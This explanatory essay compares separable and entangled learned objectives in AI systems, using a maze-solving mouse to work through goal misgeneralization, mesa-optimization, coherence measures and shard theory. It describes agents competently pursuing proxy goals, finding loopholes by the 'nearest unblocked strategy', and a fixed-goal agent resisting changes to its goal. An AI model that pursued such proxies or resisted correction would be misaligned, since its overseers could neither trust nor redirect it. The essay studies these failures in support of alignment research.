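# What separable and entangled learned objectives predict under distribution shift

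## Learned objectives and what happens when conditions change

A learned objective is a goal that an AI system picks up in training, which may differ from the goal its designers intended. The two can differ because engineers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour by hand. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They score the network on a large set of tasks, and an algorithm, usually gradient descent, repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters that improve the score. In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent that acts in an environment, and the score is a reward the agent collects when it does what the designers asked for.

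The score depends only on what the network does, so two networks that work differently inside but take the same actions in every training situation earn the same reward. A training record, however long, therefore doesn't show what process produced the behaviour. The network might store a goal as a distinct part of the system, with planning and knowledge that serve it. Or it might have many habits, each tied to the situations that trained it, which together look like the pursuit of a goal. The difference rarely matters while conditions stay as they were in training, but when they change, the two kinds of network can act differently.

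### One training record, several possible mice

The standard example is a maze game from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). It is adapted from Procgen, a collection of simple video games in which a program generates each new level. The agent is a mouse that earns reward by reaching a piece of cheese. The original game places the cheese at random. Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse with the cheese in the top-right corner, or in some versions in a region around that corner, and then tested it in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere.

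Suppose the trained mouse is at a fork in a new maze. The left path leads down to the cheese, and the right path leads to the empty top-right corner. Which path does the mouse take?

That training could have produced at least three different mice. One plans a route to the cheese. Another plans a route to the corner. The third doesn't plan, but prefers openings that lead up or right, backs out of dead ends, and steps towards cheese that is only a few squares away. All three get fed when the cheese is in the corner, so their rewards don't distinguish them. At the fork, the cheese-planner turns left and the corner-planner turns right. The third mouse's turn depends on how its habits combine, which may vary with the distance to the cheese and the layout of the walls. If the training cheese lies near the corner but not exactly in it, the corner-planner needs some other way to cover the last few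 squares, so even that mouse no longer relies on one goal alone. Experiments are needed to find out what a real network does at such forks, and *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one whose training cheese always lay within the top-right five-by-five squares.

During training, the three mice share a policy, the mapping from what an agent observes to the actions it takes. A policy describes behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that two settings of the same network's parameters can both score well on the training data and differ on the test data. Which setting a training run produces depends on the built-in leanings, or inductive biases, of the network and the algorithm, and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values. An older name for this condition is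 underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training pipeline as underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on fresh data from the training domain. The usual check, testing the system on new examples of the same kind, therefore can't distinguish between them.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved part of this as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals when, under every training condition, exactly the same policies are best for both. The theorem concerns training methods that might return any agent that is fully capable under those conditions. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a second goal that diverges badly from it elsewhere, such a method may return an agent that pursues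 the second goal elsewhere. The theorem shows that this is possible but not how likely it is. Real training methods have biases, and the theorem doesn't rule out that these could favour the cheese. It also deals only with *which* goal an agent has. The habit-driven mouse raises the further question of whether it has a goal at all, in any sense beyond a description of its behaviour.

### Proxies, shifts and two ways to fail

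The training distribution is the set of situations in training, together with how often each occurs. A distribution shift is a change in that mix between training and use, and an agent is off-distribution when it encounters situations unlike those in training. The corner in the maze is a proxy, meaning something that coincided with the intended goal in training but may not coincide with it later.

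*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines these notions precisely, using its own example of a mouse, cheese and a corner. A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for reaching the corner is also best for reaching the cheese, so training in such a maze never penalizes a corner-seeking mouse. A maze is distinguishing if some policy that is best for reaching the corner falls short of the best policy for reaching the cheese by more than a set amount, C. The shift is dangerous when only a small share α of the mazes is distinguishing in training but a large share β is distinguishing in deployment.

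Training can still produce a proxy-seeking policy when the share α is small but not zero. Suppose one training maze in a thousand has its cheese far from the corner, and rewards are scaled so that the total from any maze lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always runs for the corner then loses at most a thousandth of the available reward on average. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within a thousandth of the best score, it can produce that mouse. In general, the proxy-seeking policy remains an acceptable result of training whenever α is no larger than the margin of error. This, too, shows only that the bad outcome is possible, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave inductive biases out of their model.

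An agent can fail after a shift in two ways. In a capability failure, it becomes incompetent and achieves no recognisable goal, as when a mouse trained to find cheese in a maze bumps into walls or walks in circles. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent but pursues something other than the intended goal, as when the mouse runs through an unfamiliar maze to an empty corner. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. Either a policy that optimises some reward produced it, or an arbitrary policy with no goal did. They call the failure goal misgeneralization when the agent earns little of the intended reward and its path is more probable under the goal-directed explanation. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do the task well. A mouse that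 could not find its way to the cheese under any instructions would therefore have a capability problem.

Shah and colleagues also state that their definition of goal misgeneralization does not require the system to represent a goal internally, though the name suggests that it does. A mouse that ends up in the corner of every test maze out of habit satisfies the definition just as well as a mouse that plans its way there. Researchers have demonstrated goal misgeneralization in a range of agents, but these demonstrations do not by themselves reveal how the agents work internally.

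The distinction still matters in practice, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains. An agent might have one learned component that predicts where each action leads and another that scores the predicted results. Better predictions should reduce capability failures. But if the scoring component has a systematic error, better predictions can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

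### A stored goal or a tangle of habits

Engineers gave that two-part agent a separate place for its goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the standard formulation of whether training could produce something similar in a network that nobody designed that way. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap holds water in but is not an optimizer, because it does no such search. Gradient descent is an optimizer, and the network it produces might be one too. The paper coined the term mesa-optimizer for such a network, from the Greek for "below", as a counterpart to "meta". Training scores the network by a base objective, but the network searches using a mesa-objective,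 which no programmer specifies and which is whatever worked in training. In the paper's example, an agent is trained in mazes where all the doors are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might reliably go for the red objects.

The separable picture is the hypothesis that training produces systems with separable objectives. A separable objective is a goal stored as a distinct part of a system, which could be changed while the planning and knowledge that serve it stay the same. The planning is done by general search, which generates possible plans, predicts their results and picks the one that scores best on the goal. *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes this arrangement as a "goal slot" plus a "goal-pursuing engine", and calls it clean. If a mouse's goal were changed from reaching the corner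 to reaching the cheese, the mouse would be exactly as good at mazes as before. This hypothesis requires slightly more than a mesa-optimizer, since a network could represent an objective explicitly without anyone being able to replace it separately from the rest.

In the entangled picture, training produces a goal only in a looser sense. The objective is the joint effect of many heuristics, which are learned rules that favour certain actions when certain features are present, and no part of it can be changed alone. *Scheming AIs* calls this arrangement messy and notes that it makes a system's final goals, sub-goals, capabilities and beliefs hard to distinguish. For example, the habit-driven mouse's preference for openings that lead up and right is both know-how about mazes and part of its "goal". Turning the mouse into a cheese-seeker would mean altering many habits, which might well damage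 its ability to get through a maze.

Hubinger and colleagues also considered this alternative, and offered a toy model of when each outcome is likely. Let P be the total amount of selection that training can apply, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Training can use f(x) of these bits to build a search process that itself supplies x bits of selection in every new situation. The remaining bits tune direct responses and are divided among N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Each kind of situation therefore gets (P − f(x))/N + x bits. As N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero while x stays the same, so diverse environments favour search. Search is unnecessary in tic-tac-toe, where simple rules give perfect play.

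They admit that the model rests on questionable simplifications. Even taken at face value, it supports only the search half of the separable picture. They assume that search brings a coherent objective with it, but concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. Mixed cases are also conceivable, in which a system uses capable general-purpose planning to pursue entangled aims.

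### Three things that people call coherence

The word "coherent" in that footnote has since caused a lot of confusion, because people use it for at least three properties. Arguments about the two pictures often turn into arguments about whether AI systems are coherent or will become so.

One is competence within a single episode, meaning one run at a task from start to finish. The mouse is competent in this sense if it chooses a route, follows it and arrives, whether at the cheese or at the corner. It is not competent if it paces between two branches until time runs out. Such pacing is an example of self-undermining behaviour, in which an agent's actions defeat the results of its other actions.

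Cross-context consistency is a stronger property, which an agent has when the same goal explains its behaviour in different situations. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who proposed the "hot mess" theory that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, describes something similar, a system that acts only in pursuit of one well-defined goal. Unless we restrict what counts as a goal, everything has this property. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for the objective that a system appears to optimise, and point out that even a bottle cap has one, namely behaving like a bottle cap. "The same goal" therefore has to mean a goal that one can state without listing each situation.

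The third property, cross-sample consistency, is whether repeated attempts at the same task give the same result. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) base their measure, error-incoherence, on this property in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They run one fixed model many times on one task and split its error into a steady part (bias²) and a scattered part (variance). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. A score of 0 means the model always errs in the same way, and a score of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

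The fork example shows how error-incoherence is calculated and how far it can depart from the everyday meaning of incoherence. Suppose the same mouse faces the fork many times, and we measure squared error with the cheese path counted as 1 and the corner path as 0. If the mouse takes the corner path with probability p, its error is p, of which p² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance, so its error-incoherence is 1 − p. A mouse that always takes the corner path scores 0, one that takes it half the time scores 0.5, and one that takes it once in ten attempts scores 0.9, so the most reliable of the three is the most incoherent by this measure.

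The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this objection to Hägele and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI company Anthropic. It adds that a broken model which always gives the same answer would count as highly coherent by the paper's measure. One of the paper's authors conceded in reply that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein, another of its authors, accepted the point about the broken model but defended the measure. It describes what share of a model's error comes from variance, which is separate from how often the model errs or how consistent its successful runs are.

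A system can easily have one of the three properties without the others. A mouse that goes for any cheese within ten squares and otherwise for the corner may run every maze flawlessly, and behave identically each time it repeats a maze, without following either goal across mazes. A mouse that tosses a coin at the start, stores "cheese" or "corner" accordingly and then plans toward it has a separable objective on every run but poor cross-sample consistency. Error-incoherence, whether low or high, therefore doesn't show whether a system has a stored goal. Cross-context consistency bears more directly on the choice between the separable and the entangled picture, but it is the hardest of the three to measure, because someone first has to decide which goals are simple enough to count. Much of the dispute arises because people mean different properties. One person may say that AI systems are growing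 more coherent because they stay on course through longer tasks, while another disagrees because the systems' mistakes differ from one attempt to the next, and both can be right about the same model.

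## The view that one stored goal will be pursued competently

People who hold the separable picture expect a trained system to show cross-context consistency, even in kinds of situation that training never contained. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. In the usual notation, an agent in situation s takes whichever action a gives the largest value of

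Σ P(o | s, a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P is the agent's world model, its estimate of how likely each outcome is after each action. U is a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and it is the stored goal. General search finds the best action or, more often, the best sequence of actions.

The designers wanted a different function, V, maximized, but V is not in the formula. Hubinger and colleagues relate U and V through two nested maximizations. Training picks the parameters whose policy scores highest on the base objective (here V), and that policy is the one that scores highest on the mesa-objective (here U) encoded in those parameters. Once training ends, only the inner maximization still runs. If conditions then change so that U and V diverge, as when someone moves the cheese, the world model and the search don't get worse, because neither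 depends on V. The agent still finds the plan with the highest U, however well or badly that plan scores on V.

A shift can also damage the world model. If the floor of the maze turns to ice, the mouse may slide into walls whatever its goal is. *2-D Robustness*, a note from the work on Hubinger and colleagues' paper, therefore treats robustness as two quantities, one for capabilities and one for alignment. More robustness is not always better, because a system that gets totally confused in a new situation may be preferable to one that competently pursues the wrong thing.

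Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), gives a reason to expect a system's goal to go wrong while its skill survives. He argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that these lessons share a simple logical structure, much as facts about bags of apples share arithmetic. That structure leaves open what the system optimizes for, and in his view nothing comparable pushes the goal towards what the designers want. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, but it produced humans who understood biology well enough to invent condoms. This is a single case, and Soares acknowledges that he states much of his position without arguing for it.

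In a small experimental check, Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their trained policies on the proxy goal, which they had never used as a reward, in batches of 256 levels where it diverged from the intended goal. The pattern of proxy scores mirrored that of the intended scores, which suggested to them that the policies had kept enough skill to pursue the proxy. A good set of habits could produce the same scores, so the check supports the claim that competence survives more than the claim that the policies store a goal.

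### The mouse does arithmetic

A stored goal can include more than one desirable outcome. Suppose training left the mouse with a utility function that gives 1 for reaching the cheese and 1.5 for reaching the corner, and each run ends when the mouse reaches either. The mouse also discounts by 0.9 per step, so an outcome n steps away is worth 0.9ⁿ of its full value.

When the cheese is 6 steps away and the corner is 12, the cheese is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.53 and the corner 1.5 × 0.9¹² = 0.42, so the mouse takes the cheese. If the cheese is 10 steps away instead, its value drops to 0.35 and the mouse goes to the corner. The mouse follows one rule in every maze, taking the cheese when it is at least four steps nearer than the corner, though someone watching both runs might conclude that it has two competing habits.

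Under this utility function, straight-line distance doesn't matter. Cheese that is 10 steps away along the corridors is worth 0.35, whether it lies just behind a wall or on the far side of the maze. If an experimenter could change the mouse's choice by changing the straight-line distance while keeping the step counts the same, this utility function would be the wrong description of the mouse.

A mouse that has set off for the cheese also has no reason to turn back unless it learns something new about the maze. Each step towards the cheese multiplies the cheese's value by 1/0.9, and no single step can raise the corner's value by a larger factor.

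### Blocked routes, better maps and swapped goals

If a corridor is closed so that the shortest path to the corner takes 14 steps, the corner's value falls to 0.34. The mouse takes this detour if the cheese is 12 steps away, and so worth 0.28, but goes to the cheese instead if it is 10 steps away. Neither response needs retraining, because the mouse recalculates from the same stored numbers. A mouse that had only learned to prefer openings leading up and right might get stuck at the new wall.

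By the same reasoning, agents would find ways to achieve their goals that their designers never considered. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose learned goal is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest source of dust is the floor, so the robot cleans well. In a home with a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil.

Adding a second, better goal as a constraint may not help much, because of a problem that Ngo and colleagues, following earlier work, call the "nearest unblocked strategy". Suppose a policy has learned to value both honesty and making money, and can invent many new ways of making money. If its learned notion of honesty differs even slightly from ours, some of those ways will be honest by its standard but dishonest by ours, and a strong search for profit will tend to find them.

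Better knowledge should make an agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively, as in the two-part agent that Ngo and colleagues imagine. They also describe a real two-part agent, PlaNet, a reinforcement learning agent from 2018. It has a learned transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a learned reward model, which estimates the reward in each state. At every step, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, uses the transition model to predict where each would lead, adds up the estimated rewards along the way and uses the totals to refine its plan. In the formula above, the transition model supplies P and the reward model supplies U.

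If the reward model has a steady bias, improving only the transition model makes the agent better at reaching the states that the reward model overrates. A corner-seeking mouse with a poor transition model might reach the corner in 60 per cent of new mazes and find the cheese by accident in some of the others. With a better transition model, it might reach the corner in 95 per cent and rarely find the cheese. It would then be worse at its intended task, even though a better model of the world is the usual remedy for poor generalization.

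Hubinger and colleagues describe an even sharper case, in which the agent does its job only because it is mistaken. A cleaning robot wants to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up ceases to exist. It cleans diligently until it learns enough physics to correct that belief.

PlaNet illustrates the argument, but its designers built its components separately, so it doesn't show that training alone produces such a division. Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far networks without built-in planning learn to plan implicitly. They also allow that a policy may learn several goals, some aligned and some not, that interact in complicated ways, which departs from the view that a policy will competently pursue one stored goal.

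The most distinctive prediction is that replacing the goal redirects all the skill. Setting the corner's value to 0 should be enough to make the mouse seek the cheese. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes making AI safe this way, by finding the search process inside a trained network, finding the network's own concept of whatever we want it to pursue, and directing the search toward that concept. The proposal assumes that the network contains a search process that can take a new target, and that it represents the desired target in a form people can locate.

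A commenter on the proposal doubted that skill transfers so cleanly between goals, citing the chess engine Stockfish. Stockfish searches through possible moves, but it relies on specialized rules to judge whether a position is likely to win. If its goal were instead to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has, those rules would no longer be useful, nor would its table of solved endgames. It could still search, but it would lose much of its playing strength. The essay's author, replying to another commenter who thought heuristics were too specific to one goal, had argued that many depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. For instance, straight-line distance helps in exploring a maze whatever the destination. (A mouse could use it to search faster and still choose by step count, provided it searched thoroughly enough to find the shortest paths.) How much skill survives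 a change of goal therefore depends on how much of it relies on heuristics specific to the old goal.

### Why a search and a short goal might win

The main reason to expect training to produce this structure is compactness. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training methods tend to favour simple policies, and that a search procedure is a compressed form of the policy it produces. In their example of a single long maze, a general path-finding method has a shorter description than a policy that lists every turn, and it also solves other mazes. If a maze has 1,000 two-way forks, a list of turns takes about 1,000 bits, and a list for 50 such mazes takes about 50,000. The path-finding method stays the same size, and specifying what it should look for adds very little.

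The same pressure would favour proxies. Many more goals match the intended one in training than match it everywhere, so some of those that match only in training are probably simpler. Pursuing a proxy also requires less reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who wants to avoid pain can skip that calculation.

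*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), by johnswentworth, who also made the retargeting proposal, restated the compactness argument in terms of neural networks. The fewer parameters a policy needs, the more of the network's other parameters can vary without changing its behaviour. A compact policy therefore fills more of the space of possible parameter settings, and training is more likely to land on it. *Institutional AI* (2026) still counts compression among three pressures that make learned optimizers likely in capable systems.

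### What search costs

Ivan Vendrov replies in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that a short program can be very slow. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, which is impractically slow. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent, however, adjusts the parameters of a computation of fixed size, which Vendrov pictures as at most 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any part of that budget used to compare candidate plans is unavailable for running a better policy directly, so gradient descent might well select a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

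Hubinger and colleagues conceded much of this in 2019. They expected a penalty on description length to favour learned search and a penalty on computing time to disfavour it. They also thought that, for many models at the time, it was generally better to do most of the optimization during training and leave the network as a collection of highly tuned heuristics.

Vendrov acknowledges limits to his argument. Some tasks, such as randomized mazes, have few regularities for heuristics to exploit, so our mouse may be one of the likelier systems to use search. His argument also covers only search that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. A network might instead work more like a thermostat, which compares the current temperature with a desired one and acts on the difference. Anyone can change a thermostat's target, yet it never considers alternatives. An argument against search therefore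 does not necessarily count against stored goals.

The disagreement with johnswentworth was partly about what "search" means. For johnswentworth, a general-purpose search takes any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it, and a good search seldom compares whole plans. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store first looks for a free slot in the calendar, then picks a shop near wherever they will be. A general way to produce heuristics is to ignore all but one or two constraints, solve that easier problem, and use the answer as a guide to the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives straight-line distance as a heuristic. Search can also call itself to solve subproblems, which favours a version that accepts many different goals.

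Vendrov replied that the point about heuristics had moved him substantially towards expecting learned search, despite the computation it requires. He still rejected the compactness argument as applied to the networks of the time. He thought training favours parameters with a small total magnitude rather than short programs. He argued that if most parameters were free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink a language model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they had managed about 2 before performance fell sharply. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, had unfinished mathematics suggesting that small magnitude and low complexity might roughly coincide, and Vendrov agreed that this would matter a great deal if true.

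Vendrov also thought that self-calling search would help only networks that feed their results back into themselves, which the language models of 2022 mostly did not do. That objection is weaker now because current language models can write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each word they write becomes input for the next step, so the depth of the network no longer fixes the number of sequential steps. Hubinger and colleagues had expected that the ability to save and recall intermediate results would favour learned search.

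### Does a general intelligence need a fixed goal at the top?

Even if the defenders of search are right, a network could contain a lot of capable search without having a single goal that directs it. The blogger nostalgebraist makes this point in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can reason and plan across most domains about as well as people can.) According to the essay, much writing on AI risk assumes that an AGI will have one final goal that never changes, and an outermost loop that uses all the system's abilities to pursue it. Later discussions call such a system a wrapper-mind, because the goal is wrapped around the abilities.

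The wrapper explains none of the abilities. If an AI that wants to maximize paperclips plays excellent chess, it does so because it has a routine for winning at chess, and the paperclip goal doesn't help it choose moves. The same is true of broader skills such as planning or proving theorems. Humans are the usual example of intelligence that took off, and they have no wrapper, since their goals change over time and they often welcome the change. A familiar argument is that an agent with a fixed goal will resist having it altered, because it would achieve less of what it now wants. nostalgebraist accepts this but points out that it applies only to an agent that already has a wrapper, so it can't explain how training would create one.

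The objection applies directly to johnswentworth's case for search. A search process that calls itself on subproblems is useful because it accepts one goal after another. Finding one would show that a network has a search process that can serve many goals, but not whether any one goal is permanently at the top. A commenter on the retargeting proposal asked why gradient descent hadn't already hard-coded a final goal, if doing so wouldn't cripple the system. johnswentworth answered that only the outermost call to the search needs a new target, and that the system can go on setting itself subproblems as before. The commenter granted that a learned program could plausibly be built that way, but still expected real systems to rely more on skills specific to their training, with search in a minor role.

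*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* tries to supply the missing reason. It concedes that heuristics are often faster and just as good, and that a collection of them can closely approximate the training objective in many environments. But it argues that in a sufficiently diverse set of environments, any such collection will eventually diverge from the objective, and training will correct it. The agent would also face situations with scarce resources, where spending time on any other goal reduces its reward. The essay concludes that training pushes agents towards an explicit goal that they pursue above all else, although it does not expect clean wrapper-minds to result.

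A long reply to that essay separates two claims that the essay had treated as one, the first about how an agent's motivation is organized and the second about what the motivation is for. An agent that understands its situation and has a fixed goal that only correlates with the training objective can score as well in training as one that pursues the objective itself. Diverse training doesn't settle how the agent is organized, either. The essay had argued that an agent facing constant novelty needs machinery for generating new heuristics, and that this machinery must rank above the heuristics it produces. The critic saw no reason it couldn't be a subroutine that existing heuristics call when the agent meets something unfamiliar. In the exchange that followed, the author said he was ambivalent about whether the generator is a fixed wrapper or emerges from the population of learned influences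 that shard theory describes, each active only in some contexts.

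## The view that many context-bound heuristics will produce mixed behaviour

Shard theory is the most developed version of the entangled picture. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022, at first to explain human values. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, summarised it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), using the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke. After many such events, the person has a lasting inclination towards friendship that influences decisions in some situations but not others. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard, and think human values consist of shards.

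The theory extends to AI because reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever came before a reward. Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), illustrates how crude this process can be with a baby that gets a lollipop into its mouth. A simple learning rule might then strengthen everything new that the baby's brain did in the last 30 seconds. That includes reaching for a bright red disc, which will work again, some random twitches, and perhaps crying, which brought the disc within reach. Useful responses keep earning reward and link up with one another, while the twitches survive, if at all, as "rote tics". Udell concludes that a simple agent will learn many proxies for reward, including almost any it can represent that helped even slightly in training.

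The same reasoning applies to the mouse. The simplest reinforcement learning methods make every action in a rewarded run more likely in the situation where the agent took it. Early in a run, when the mouse is far from the cheese, most rewarded moves are up or right. The last few moves are towards nearby cheese. Training could therefore leave the mouse with a corner habit that operates almost everywhere and a cheese habit that is strong only near cheese.

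### An agent as a sum of votes

Beren (2022), in *ML Interpretation Shard Theory*, restates the theory in terms of neural networks. Shards become loosely connected parts of a network, each of which produces some behaviour that earned reward in the past. Each part is active to the degree that the present situation resembles the ones that led to reward. The active parts then compete to determine the action. A simple way to write this is

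score(a, s) = Σ wᵢ(s) × vᵢ(a, s),

where the sum runs over the heuristics. The vote vᵢ(a, s) is how strongly heuristic i favours action a in situation s, and the weight wᵢ(s) is how closely s resembles the situations that trained that heuristic. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

chance of a = e^score(a, s) / Σ e^score(b, s),

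where this sum runs over all the available actions b.

Here the weights change with the situation and no single term is the goal, whereas U in the planner's formula gave each outcome the same value wherever the agent was.

Beren notes that a network need not work this way. It might compare several interpretations of its situation before choosing one action, so the competition is over what the agent perceives. Or each reward might slightly adjust the whole network, leaving "one big circuit" with no distinct shards. The evidence in 2022 was mixed. The image-recognition network InceptionV1 looked more like one big circuit because each of its later features depended on many earlier ones, but researchers had found some fairly independent circuits in language models. Beren knew of almost no work on the internals of reasonably large networks trained by this kind of reinforcement learning.

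These possibilities differ in how entangled the mouse would be. If its shards are distinct circuits, an engineer could delete the cheese habit and leave the corner habit intact. The objective would still be entangled, because nobody could give the cheese habit a new target without losing its skill. If the shards are all part of one big circuit, it might be impossible even to delete one habit without affecting the other.

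### The same path length, a different choice

Suppose the mouse is at a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the corner. The corner habit adds 1 to the corner path's score. The cheese habit adds 2e^(−d/4) to the cheese path's score, where the weight e^(−d/4) depends on d, the straight-line distance to the cheese in squares.

In one maze the cheese is behind a wall, at a straight-line distance of 2, and the path to it takes 10 steps. The weighted vote for the cheese is 2e^(−0.5) = 1.21, so the mouse chooses it with probability e^1.21 / (e^1.21 + e^1) = 0.553. In another maze the path still takes 10 steps, but the straight-line distance is 6. The vote falls to 2e^(−1.5) = 0.45 and the probability to 0.365. The probability is 0.5 at a straight-line distance of about 2.8.

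The planning mouse counts only steps, so it would make the same choice in both mazes. The habit-driven mouse responds to straight-line distance because this distance was part of the situation in which its cheese habit was rewarded.

"Mixed behaviour" can mean several things. An agent might competently pursue different goals in different contexts. It might use fragments of skill without pursuing any goal. Or its actions might undermine one another. These behaviours would look different after a distribution shift, and different people predict them.

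### Competent pursuit of different goals

Turner expects an agent to pursue different goals competently in different contexts. In Turner's example, an agent starts on the left of each training maze and has to reach a red exit somewhere in the right half. Training might give it one component that favours going right and another that favours going to red things. In a new maze, the agent might go right when it sees nothing red and go to a red square when it sees one. It would do both well, so a person watching only one kind of maze would think it had a single clear goal.

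Such an agent can still reason about consequences. Turner distinguishes making decisions on the basis of predicted results from searching for whatever best serves one objective that never changes. The vote formula shows how an agent could do the former without the latter. Suppose each heuristic bases its votes on predicted outcomes, so that

vᵢ(a, s) = Σ P(o | s, a) × uᵢ(o),

where uᵢ(o) is how much heuristic i favours outcome o, and P is the agent's world model, as before. Adding up the weighted votes gives

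score(a, s) = Σ P(o | s, a) × Uₛ(o), where Uₛ(o) = Σ wᵢ(s) × uᵢ(o).

This is the planner's formula, but with a utility function Uₛ that changes with the situation s. If all the weights were constant, Uₛ would be the same everywhere, and an agent that picked the highest score would behave exactly like one with a single stored goal. Turner's prediction therefore depends on the weights varying between situations. It is compatible with a very good world model, because better knowledge would make the agent more effective at whatever it was pursuing at the time but would not by itself make it pursue the same thing everywhere.

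### Skills that don't add up

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* calls entangled systems messy and separable ones clean. Its section *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* relates messiness to the older idea of "sphex-ish" systems. The word comes from *Sphex*, a genus of digger wasps whose nesting routine looks purposeful until someone disturbs it. A sphex-ish system appears to pursue a goal because its rules happen to serve that goal in familiar conditions. If conditions change slightly, the system may still follow its rules, but they no longer serve the goal.

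Suppose the mouse trained only in narrow corridors and is now in a large open room. Its preference for openings that lead up or right gives it little guidance, because every direction is open. Its rule for backing out of dead ends never applies, and the cheese is too far away to attract it. It may well wander around the room. Its habits don't conflict, and each works as it did in training, but together they no longer make the mouse look for the cheese or the corner. This is a capability failure, whereas Turner's agent would stay competent.

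Carlsmith does not expect advanced AI systems to run mostly on context-bound heuristics, and he treats this "sphex-ishness" as a matter of degree, with humans somewhere in the middle. People can reason through an unfamiliar task, but they also take a cookie from a jar they are walking past without having decided to. Varied environments favour explicit reasoning, while pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of situations favours rules of thumb. A trader with the right instincts for the bond market will often outperform one who reasons about every trade, although those instincts would misfire in cryptocurrency. Since every real system has limited resources and training, Carlsmith thinks even somewhat superhuman AI will plausibly remain sphex-ish to some extent. One of his examples is AlphaStar, an AI trained to play the strategy game StarCraft, which adapted flexibly enough to win but was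 brittle in other ways.

Messiness also affects what happens when someone changes a system's goal. If skills and goals were separable, all the system's skill would serve the new goal. Carlsmith gives the example of two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages so that he can donate to animal welfare, while Fred simply enjoys doing the work efficiently. Bob would probably do the job worse despite trying his best, because he would be gentler with the animals and distracted by horror. His compassion is part of both what he wants and how he notices and handles things. Carlsmith acknowledges that many people, such as spies, perform well at jobs they take for other reasons.

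None of this makes messy systems safe. Humans are messy, and some of them seek power very effectively.

### Actions that defeat each other

The habit-driven mouse can also get stuck between two goals that it knows how to reach. Suppose it is in a corridor that leads right towards the corner. The cheese is behind the wall above the corridor, and the only way round to it starts at the left end. On one square, the cheese is two columns to the right and two rows up, so its straight-line distance is 2.83. On the next square to the right, the cheese is one column to the right and two rows up, so the distance is 2.24. On both squares, the corner habit votes 1 for right and the cheese habit correctly votes for left. The mouse always takes the action with the most votes.

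| Square | Vote for left (cheese) | Vote for right (corner) | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 1 | Right |
| Second | 1.14 | 1 | Left |

The mouse steps right, then left, and keeps moving between the two squares forever. Both habits rely on perfect knowledge of the maze, but the weights change just enough between the squares to reverse each decision. A planner with fixed values would have no reason to turn back. If the habit-driven mouse sampled its moves from a softmax, it would eventually wander away, and a memory of its earlier choice could also break the loop.

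Pope and Turner expect training to remove most behaviour of this sort, since an agent that keeps changing direction earns little reward. That is plausible for situations that come up in training. But the mouse was trained with cheese near the corner, where its two habits usually led to the same move, so training had few chances to correct the conflict between them.

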